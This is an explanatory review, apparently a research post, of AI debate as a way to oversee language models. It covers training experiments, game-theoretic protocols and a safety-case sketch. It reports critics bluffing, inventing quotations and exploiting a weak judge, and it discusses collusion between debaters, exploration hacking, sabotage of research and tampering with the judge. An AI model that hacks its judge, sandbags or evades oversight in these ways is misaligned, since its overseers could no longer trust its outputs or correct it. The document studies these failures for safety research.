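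The researchers therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs, with a penalty that grew with the number of words over the limit. The critic's private reasoning had no length limit. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, but at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

The main result depends on this restriction. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players. If the critic's win rate approached 100%, developers could see the problem without an answer key. It would be harder to notice a critic that wins somewhat more often than it should.

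A word limit keeps the critic from overwhelming the judge, but it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. The critic can usually explain a wrong step in a competition problem in 100 words, but a flaw in a large program or a research plan may take more.

### A weaker judge and a chance to reply

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The judge could no longer solve most problems on its own, so it had to rely more on the players.

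With the weakened judge, reward hacking was worst without a critic, milder with one, and mildest when the proposer could also answer the critique. Accuracy improved in the same order. Training with the weakened judge and a rebuttal led to almost the same accuracy as training with the standard judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary runs with the standard judge, adding a rebuttal had not helped.

The transcripts look worse than the scores. The critic mostly bluffed when faced with a judge that could hardly check anything. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and emphasized its accusations with bold type and capital letters. The proposer's rebuttal was in the same style. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had read a rebuttal.

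Most studies of untrained debaters had found little or no benefit from extra rounds, so this is some of the better evidence that a reply can matter in training. It doesn't show why, because the rebuttal both adds information and takes the last word away from the critic, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

### Models told to give wrong answers

In another set of runs, the proposer was prompted to solve each problem in private and then present a convincing solution with a wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower than with the ordinary prompt, but training raised it to about the same peak. By the end of training, the proposer no longer followed the instruction.

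The researchers suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a mistake. Early attempts to mislead were also clumsy. The proposer sometimes jumped to an answer that its own working contradicted, or mentioned in the visible solution that it was supposed to be wrong.

This result is encouraging for training with a judge in general, but it is only partly about debate, because the baseline without a critic also overcame the instruction. As in the main experiment, debate's advantage was a higher peak and a judge that was harder to exploit.

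Misalignment induced by a prompt is also mild. A model that learned to mislead its developers earlier in training might not stop so easily, and it might cooperate with its copy in the other role. The DeepMind post acknowledges that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try their hardest to win, and it assumes that training starts before the model is misaligned enough to collude.

When the researchers told the critic to mislead a weakened judge as well, training did not correct this behavior. The critic invented errors and the judge believed them, but the proposer's accuracy still reached roughly its usual peak.

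### Simpler protections did not work

Kenton and colleagues also tried two ways of protecting the judge without a critic. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions to the same problem, since an error might be more obvious beside a correct solution. But reward hacking came sooner than in the baseline, because the comparison trained the model more efficiently towards whatever the judge preferred.

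In the second, the proposer had to write its solution in short numbered steps so the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers think following the format took effort away from the mathematics.

In DeepMind's preliminary runs, debates that allowed a draw and debates with an untrained critic did no better than the baseline. The researchers conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. This conflicts with Arcadia Alignment's best-of-N results, where an ordinary critic already gave nearly all the benefit. Full training may optimize the proposer much more strongly than choosing among ten or twenty answers does, enough to defeat a critic that isn't also learning. But the DeepMind study gives no figures for its untrained critics, so this explanation still needs to be tested.

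### A critic that knew more than it could convey

The critic's reward stopped rising early in training, possibly because the critic had reached the limit of its ability. To test this, the researchers froze the proposer and trained the critic on known answers in two ways. In one, the critic was rewarded for correctly stating whether a solution was right. It learned this reasonably well, including on new problems.

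In the other version, the critic earned a reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. It improved only slowly. The critic could recognize errors but had trouble convincing the judge, either because the verdicts were too noisy to learn from or because the judge rarely changed them.

The rules may have made this harder because the judge had to rule on the final answer, not the reasoning. Even if the critic exposes a bad step, the answer could be right by luck, so a careful judge has to solve the problem again to be sure. In theory, debate spares the judge that work by reducing a dispute to one step that it can check.

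This result makes it less likely that a cleverer critic alone would close the rest of the gap to RLVR. It also matters for honesty, because training does little to favour honesty if telling the truth about a flaw earns little more reward than a confident bluff.

### The same kind of game with open models

Kenton and colleagues compare their study with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), whose results were more mixed. Wells and colleagues trained the open model Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic, and used the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The problems came from the two hardest levels of MATH, a widely used set of competition math problems.

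In the shorter version of the game, the critic responded once to a proposed solution. In the longer version, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic gave a final speech. The researchers compared both versions with consultancy, which they expected to perform worst, and with RLVR, which they expected to perform best. Each training step used 512 debates, and 100 steps of the longer version cost about $250.

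With the Llama judge, accuracy on held-out problems rose under every method. Both versions of debate ended between consultancy and RLVR, as the researchers had predicted. With Qwen3-30B as the judge, the methods gave nearly the same results, because that judge distinguished right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly from the start.

In the longer debates with the Llama judge, however, the share of correct verdicts fell sharply after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct answers. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, whether or not it contained an error. In the longer debates, it first agreed with the proposer, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same behaviour appeared more slowly with the stronger judge.

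The evidence for higher accuracy is preliminary. The published curves come from one random seed, so another run might have ranked the methods differently. The researchers also spent more effort on the debate prompts than on the consultancy prompts. They did no run with an untrained critic, so the experiment can't show whether training the critic helped the proposer.

Guan and Hou report in *When Debate Fails* (2026) that reinforcement learning failed on prover-estimator debate, even with rewards designed to match the theory.

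### Why the critics behaved differently

In both experiments, debate raised the proposer's accuracy and the critic learned to attack correct answers. Their conclusions differ on how far the critic's attacks corrupted the judge.

| | Gemini experiment | Qwen experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or Qwen3-30B |
| Problems | Hard for the starting model | Mostly within its reach |
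| Length of a critique | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer if there was a rebuttal | Critic |
| Measure of the judge | Matthews coefficient | Share of correct verdicts |
| Accuracy without a critic | Rose, then fell | Rose |
| Judge's reliability with a critic | Stable for much longer | Fell |

Kenton and colleagues consider the difficulty of the problems the most important factor. Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge solutions to them well, so they think the researchers had to restrict its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Easy problems could also explain the critic's behaviour. If nine solutions in ten are correct, the critic has no real error to point out in nine debates out of ten, and can win those only by misleading the judge. On harder problems, it can win more often by looking for real errors.

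Length probably mattered as well. A 768-token critique is several times as long as the DeepMind limits allowed, and the longer Qwen debates gave the critic two speeches. When Kenton and colleagues removed their limit, their critic also came to dominate. Their main result may therefore depend as much on the word limit as on the harder problems.

Speaking last helps the critic, but it can't explain the difference alone, because the critic also spoke last in the main DeepMind runs. Speaking last may matter more when the judge is weak. When Kenton and colleagues used a weakened judge, the critic bluffed and the judge believed it, much as in the Qwen experiment. Giving the proposer a final reply helped.

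The two studies also measured the judge differently. Elasky and colleagues note that a judge's raw accuracy can hide whether it tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones, and it can also exaggerate the damage to training. In another invented example, 90 of 100 answers are right. The judge first accepts 85 of the right answers and 5 of the wrong ones. After the critic becomes harsher, the judge accepts 45 right answers and 1 wrong one.

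| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 85 of 90 | 45 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Judge accuracy | 90% | 54% |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| Average reward for right answers minus wrong ones | 0.44 | 0.40 |

Judge accuracy has collapsed, but right answers still receive much higher rewards than wrong ones. The algorithm in the Qwen experiment compared each proposal's reward with the average for eight proposals to the same problem, so a general rise in rejections largely cancels out and training can still favour the better proposals. This is probably how the proposer kept improving while the judge rejected more and more of its correct proposals.

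### Does a dishonest critic matter?

Kenton and colleagues argue that the critic's honesty is mostly unimportant, because a developer who trains a model through debate needs only the proposer's first answer after deployment. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as strongly as possible whatever the truth. The critic may lie, as long as its attacks improve the proposer's answers.

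Both experiments offer some support. In the Qwen experiment, accuracy rose while the critic's objections became less and less honest. In the DeepMind runs with a weakened judge and a critic told to mislead the judge, the proposer did about as well as against an ordinary critic.

This defence works only while attacks hurt wrong answers more than right ones. Suppose the judge gives one verdict per debate and accepts 2% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. A proposer that writes eight correct solutions to a problem will then lose all eight debates about 85% of the time and learn nothing from that problem. If bluffs work best against correct solutions that are hard to explain, training will push the proposer towards simpler wrong ones. Accuracy collapsed in the DeepMind runs without a word limit, which shows that a critic can do real harm.

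A developer would also find it hard to tell whether a dishonest critic was still useful. A falling win rate for the proposer could mean that its answers are getting worse, that the critic is finding errors more reliably, or that the judge is becoming easier to mislead. Testing on problems with known answers would help, but the critic's lies might mislead the judge more often on problems that nobody can check.

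Another difficulty is that the proposer and the critic were the same model in both experiments, so rewarding the critic for bluffing also changed the model that users would receive. The DeepMind post presents debate mainly as protection against emergent misalignment, in which a model rewarded for exploiting flaws in its training becomes more willing to behave badly elsewhere. Rewarding a critic for making up errors could cause the same problem, because the critic is also exploiting a flaw in its training.

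Neither experiment tested whether the trained proposer had become more deceptive outside the debate. Using separate models for the two roles would keep the critic's learned behavior out of the deployed model, but Kenton and colleagues point out that this would double the memory needed for the weights. A less demanding first step would be to compare the model's honesty on unrelated tasks before and after training.

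The critic may also look less harmful in mathematics than it would be elsewhere. A judge can reject a false objection to a calculation by redoing the calculation. It can't check this way whether an essay is well written or a research plan is promising, so an unsupported objection may work as well against a good answer as against a bad one. Kenton and colleagues want to try debate on tasks like these next. Since such tasks have no answer key, they suggest training with smaller models and using a more powerful model, kept out of the training, to estimate whether the answers are really improving.

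## What game theory promises and what training reaches

The critics in the Gemini and Qwen experiments learned to bluff, although in theory an honest player should beat a bluffing one. The theory describes players who already play as well as they can. Since 2018, researchers have tried to give those players realistic limits on computing power, but each version adds new restrictions on the arguments the players can use.

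### What perfect debaters can settle

In their 2018 theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With two perfect debaters, such a judge can decide any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

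The proof turns a question into a game. Any yes-or-no question *q* in PSPACE has an equivalent statement of the form

there is an *x*₀ such that, for every *x*₁, there is an *x*₂ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

where *H* is the judge. Alice makes the "there is" moves and Bob makes the "for every" moves. If the true answer is yes, Alice has a winning reply to anything Bob does. If it is no, Bob has one.

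Irving and colleagues give counting primes as an example. Suppose the question is how many primes there are from 1 to 32. The answer is 11, but Alice claims 12. She must also give a count for each half of the range. The true counts are 6 and 5, so to reach 12 she has to misstate at least one, and she gives 6 and 6. Bob challenges the second half. Alice splits that half, and Bob again picks a part with a false count. After five splits, Alice is defending the claim that a single number, say 25, is prime. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and whether that one number is prime. For a range of a trillion numbers, 40 splits would be enough.

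Bob's job is harder because he has to know how many primes each range contains. For numbers with hundreds of digits, no known method could count them in time. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only".

### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. They found several dishonest tactics and changed the rules to stop them. Some debaters made a vague statement and later claimed it had meant whatever suited them. To prevent this, the researchers introduced cross-examination, which lets the opponent question a copy of the debater saved earlier in the debate, which doesn't know what has happened since. In theory, cross-examination also extends debate to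 a larger class of problems than PSPACE.

Researchers studying debate found no fix for obfuscated arguments, long arguments in which both debaters know some step must be wrong but neither can tell which.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The honest debater shows that it isn't prime by running a standard test and proving that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number *X* and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below *X* and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to learn something about where the factors are to say which. A debater who could tell which claim was false for every *X* could find the factors.

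Barnes and Christiano don't expect this trick to work, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof. Their physics examples were harder to tell from honest arguments. In one honest argument, less than half of the tree of subclaims had about 30 nodes. At the ends of its branches, the two sides' probabilities differed by at most about four percentage points. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step to side with the honest debater.

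Checking steps at random helps very little. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of them false, and the judge checks 20 at random. The judge has a 2% chance of finding the flaw. If the judge initially thought the argument was equally likely to be honest or obfuscated, finding 20 correct steps should lower the probability of obfuscation only from 50% to 49.5%. The judge would need to check 950 steps to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

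A debater can build such an argument without knowing where it fails. In the method Barnes and Christiano describe, the debater picks a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. It argues that the subclaim supports the answer, then repeats the process on the subclaim. After enough repetitions, it has a supply of plausible false assumptions, from which almost anything follows. A debater could easily learn this strategy, since training only rewards it for sounding convincing at each step.

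The problem also affects honest experts. An expert may be justifiably 90% sure of an answer from long experience, yet unable to write an argument that a layperson could check line by line. If the only checkable argument is long and unlike the expert's own reasoning, the expert may be unable to find an error in it either. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can rely on an argument only if it is small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it fails only when many steps are wrong.

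### Writing everything out

The 2023 doubly-efficient debate protocol limits the work the honest side must do. An honest debater with realistic computing power can always win, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument in a form people can check.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the work involved with the example of a model that submits a large change to a program. The model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In recursive debate, the debaters explain only the part they disagree about. A reviewer might dispute one function, then one line of it, until the judge only has to look up which version of a software library is in use.

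### Asking for probabilities instead of flaws

Prover-estimator debate keeps this narrowing down but changes Bob's job. Bob, the estimator, no longer has to find the false step. He states how likely each step is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. The game runs as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes. A program draws yes or no at random with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
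2. Alice calls Bob's probability too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims, and a fixed rule determines how their answers combine.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The program draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities, combines them and compares the result with his earlier probability for the whole claim.
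5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. In the last round, a human judgment on a basic claim replaces the random draw.

Alice's reward in each round is

weight × *a* × (outcome − *p*)

where *p* is Bob's probability and the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The value of *a* is 1 if Alice called the probability too low, −1 if she called it too high, and 0 if she called it about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

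Suppose Alice falsely claims that a number like RSA-2048 is prime. She divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. At each level of an ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess which of ten ranges contains a factor. With five levels, he would succeed once in 100,000 debates.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob runs a quick test, learns that the number isn't prime and gives Alice's claim a probability of 0. He says exactly one of her ten subclaims is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice can't tell which one is false either. If she picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so she averages zero. She also averages zero if she says 90% is too high.

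Bob's probabilities have to be consistent. If he treated the ten subclaims as independent, the probability that all of them are true would be about 35% (0.9¹⁰), which contradicts his original probability of 0. Alice could profit by claiming that 0 is too low.

If Alice did know which range contained the factor, she could exploit Bob's ignorance. The proof prevents this by letting Bob consult Alice's strategy as he forms his probabilities. With a limited amount of extra computation, he can then produce probabilities that she cannot, on average, tell from the truth.

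When Alice is honest, a dishonest Bob can give false probabilities for several rounds, but eventually he must either tell the truth or face the human judgment. The weights grow each round, so Alice's gain at that point outweighs all her earlier losses.

### Arguments that survive small doubts

Bob can also use vague doubt against a true argument. If the conclusion needs all 100 steps, he can give each step a 1% chance of being wrong and insist that exactly one of them is. On his account the conclusion is then certain to be wrong, although no single probability looks unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related.

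The chain of 100 steps has ρ = 100. An argument that rests on a majority of studies is much more stable. Suppose 80 of 120 studies find that a drug works. The majority disappears only if at least 20 of those 80 are wrong. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, the average number of errors is 0.8, so the chance of 20 or more errors is at most 0.8/20, or 4%, which gives ρ = 4.

Stability makes precise what Barnes and Christiano meant by a robust argument. Prover-estimator debate therefore rejects the long, fragile arguments that made obfuscation a problem, because it can't tell the true ones from the false ones. An honest prover needs only one stable argument for an answer, but some true answers may not have one. The paper's title refers to avoiding obfuscation, while the abstract claims only to "mitigate" it.

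Alice must also know the right answer to every subclaim she uses, a condition the researchers call provability. Irving explains in a forum comment that stability isn't enough by itself, because a mathematical transformation can spread almost any problem over a huge number of pieces of evidence. This makes the argument stable but leaves Alice with claims she can't answer.

Three researchers found a mistake in the original preprint's definition of stability, repaired the main theorem and became co-authors. The corrected version of July 2026 uses the overall probability that each subclaim is wrong, whereas the original used probabilities that depended on the other subclaims.

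### How small the reward for honesty can be

If Alice's argument is stable with parameter ρ and has depth *d*, the theorem guarantees her an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) when she is honest. For any other strategy, there is a Bob who can hold her average payoff to

P(Alice's answer is right)/ρ^(*d*+1) + η

where η is an error that Bob can reduce with more computation. When Bob plays this well, Alice can get close to the honest payoff only by being right almost every time. As in the prover-verifier theorem, the solution is a Stackelberg equilibrium, but here the prover commits first.

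These quantities can make training difficult. With ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096, although the reward in the last round can be as large as 1. If Bob's last probability is 0.9 and well calibrated, Alice's reward in that round has a standard deviation of 0.3 when she bets that it is too high or too low. A developer would need about 1.5 million such debates to reduce the standard error of the average reward to 1/4,096. Shallower debates and more stable arguments would greatly reduce the number needed.

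The bound on Bob's computation includes the factor 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each level, so ten subclaims give a factor of about a billion. The factor comes from the method in the proof, which lists a probability for every combination of answers. A neural network might find a method that needs less computation, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use Alice's average payoff to check whether training has succeeded. This check doesn't require an answer key, but it works only if Bob plays close to his best, because a dishonest Alice could also earn a high payoff against a weak Bob.

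### The premises of a safety case

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer would have to establish before relying on such a protocol. Its example is a hypothetical, slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and returns something like a research paper. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results.

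The sketch has four main claims. The table separates them into eight premises and compares each with the evidence.

| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Models with realistic computing power can play the game almost optimally | A proof, for stable arguments |
| Training finds this near-optimal play | Mixed results from a few training runs |
| The model does not hold back from exploring | No direct test in debate training |
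| A short debate gives the same result as examining the whole argument | Obfuscated arguments defeated this in human debates |
| Small errors in subclaims rarely change the conclusion | None offered in the sketch |
| Human judgments are reliable enough, and a model can imitate them | Several experiments, with mixed results |
| Further training keeps the error rate low during use | No test in debate training |
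| The remaining errors cannot add up to serious harm | Depends mainly on where and how the company uses the agent |

Experiments have tested the premise about judges more than any other. Judges' random mistakes should average out over training, but systematic ones would not. The human studies found both corrections and biases, and Arnesen and colleagues showed that a model can learn to imitate human verdicts reasonably well on questions about stories.

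The evidence that training reaches near-optimal play is weaker. In the DeepMind experiment, the proposer and critic eventually stopped improving. This could mean they were near an equilibrium, or that they were stuck with mediocre strategies that small changes couldn't improve. Buhl and colleagues distinguish these two outcomes and admit that their evidence for equilibrium is weak, because it comes from results showing that computers can efficiently solve games small enough to write out as a table, and a game between language models is too large for that.

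A model could also deliberately avoid good strategies, which is called exploration hacking. If it never tries a behaviour that would be highly rewarded, training can't reinforce that behaviour. A debater might, for instance, never use a certain counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. The DeepMind runs in which the proposer was prompted to give wrong answers come nearest to testing this, but a model that succeeded at exploration hacking would have given no right answers, whereas this proposer gave some and training reinforced them.

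Buhl and colleagues suggest freezing the trained Alice and training Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is evidence that she was not holding back. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to get a reliable guarantee, which they call a major gap. Without one, a stable reward curve could mean that both players are at their best or that both are avoiding the same moves.

Even perfect play might not lead to the truth. Some knowledge, such as a feeling for which research project is promising, may be impossible to defend step by step. A dishonest prover could also give a word one meaning in one subclaim and another meaning elsewhere. The judge may miss the change if it sees only one subclaim at the end. Cross-examination was meant to catch this trick, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

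### A first attempt to train the estimator and prover

In "When Debate Fails", a June 2026 conference paper, Guan and Hou tried to train models to play prover-estimator debate. The prover and estimator began as separate copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, and they also tried versions with three and eight billion parameters. The task was again QuALITY. The prover broke the claim that a particular answer was correct into subclaims, and the estimator gave a probability for each. Stronger models (GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0) then judged whether the final subclaim was true.

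The main training lasted up to 100 iterations. At every iteration, the estimator learned from subclaims that the stronger models had labelled true or false. The researchers measured its accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (*y* − *p*)², where *y* is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one, and *p* is the probability the estimator gave that the subclaim was true. Lower scores are better, and an estimator that always answers 50% scores 0.25. The prover learned by reinforcement learning only at every fifth iteration, so it had at most 20 rounds of updates.

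Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far its output probabilities had moved, stayed almost flat. Larger models showed the same pattern, although the eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 iterations.

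In a published debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the models played little of the intended game. The prover's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The estimator gave estimates close to 50% at every level, even though it had the story in its prompt.

Guan and Hou's abstract describes a more dramatic outcome, in which agents converge on degenerate strategies that exploit the estimator or on play that conveys no information. The reported results fit the second description better, because a prover that has barely changed can't have learned a new exploit. The abstract also mentions an analysis of the models' internal representations, but the paper doesn't present one.

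The theorem describes what happens at equilibrium, so the experiment doesn't count against it, and Guan and Hou agree that they haven't refuted it. They argue that the failure comes from a structural mismatch between the theory's incentives and gradient-based training, not merely from small scale, but their evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. They list model size first among the limitations, kept the debates shallow and didn't specifically test for obfuscated arguments. The training also departed from the protocol, because the estimator learned from labels on the subclaims instead of from winning and losing against the prover.

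QuALITY may have been a poor choice as well. The answer to a question about a story often depends on one or two passages, and it isn't clear how to break such an answer into a tree of subclaims. A task that divides naturally into subclaims, such as checking a long calculation, would give the prover a better chance of learning to decompose a claim.

The study is still useful evidence on whether training can find good play. The protocol requires a model to write coherent subclaims and assign them calibrated probabilities, and small models could do neither well enough for learning to start. Ordinary debate requires less of its players, and the larger Gemini and Qwen models did improve at it. Guan and Hou recommend training the estimator alone until its probabilities are reliable, restricting the kinds of subclaims the prover can make, and only then training both players and testing them on obfuscated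 arguments.

Nobody has yet done that last test with trained debaters. Irving thinks the oversight experiments since 2020 have been too underpowered to detect the problem, and hopes for more studies with people and for datasets built around obfuscated arguments. The DeepMind results fit his complaint, because a critic who can explain an error in 100 words isn't facing an obfuscated argument. Debate's success on competition mathematics therefore doesn't show what would happen when the critic knows an answer is wrong but can't find the mistake.

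### Irving and Yudkowsky on how hard the problem is

*Transcript* (gustaf, 2026) records a 90-minute discussion of scalable oversight in August 2026 between Irving, now chief scientist at Resolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist known for his pessimism about AI alignment. They began by listing beliefs they expected each other to reject. Yudkowsky said that superalignment, which means aligning AI systems far more capable than people, is beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

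Yudkowsky's claim is about institutions as well as techniques, and the safety case gives it some support. A company would have to establish every premise while competing with other companies, and nobody has a method for establishing some of them. The proofs also assume that the players can only exchange messages. A system trained hard to win, and capable enough to plan, might try to tamper with the judge or the computer running the debate, and no reward rule inside the game can rule that out.

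The sketch, which Irving co-wrote, doesn't claim to cover such a system. It assumes an agent that is not extremely superhuman and is confined to an offline data centre that is reset regularly. Irving and his co-authors think gradual progress on the missing premises is possible and worthwhile within those limits. Even if Yudkowsky is right about far more capable systems, debate could still help train the ones that come before them. That would matter most if developers could use those earlier systems to do alignment research they could trust.

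Irving doesn't expect companies to rely on debate alone either. When Tom Reed asked him in an interview how OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind plan to deal with misaligned superintelligence, he described a combination of character training, some form of scalable oversight and a lot of monitoring.
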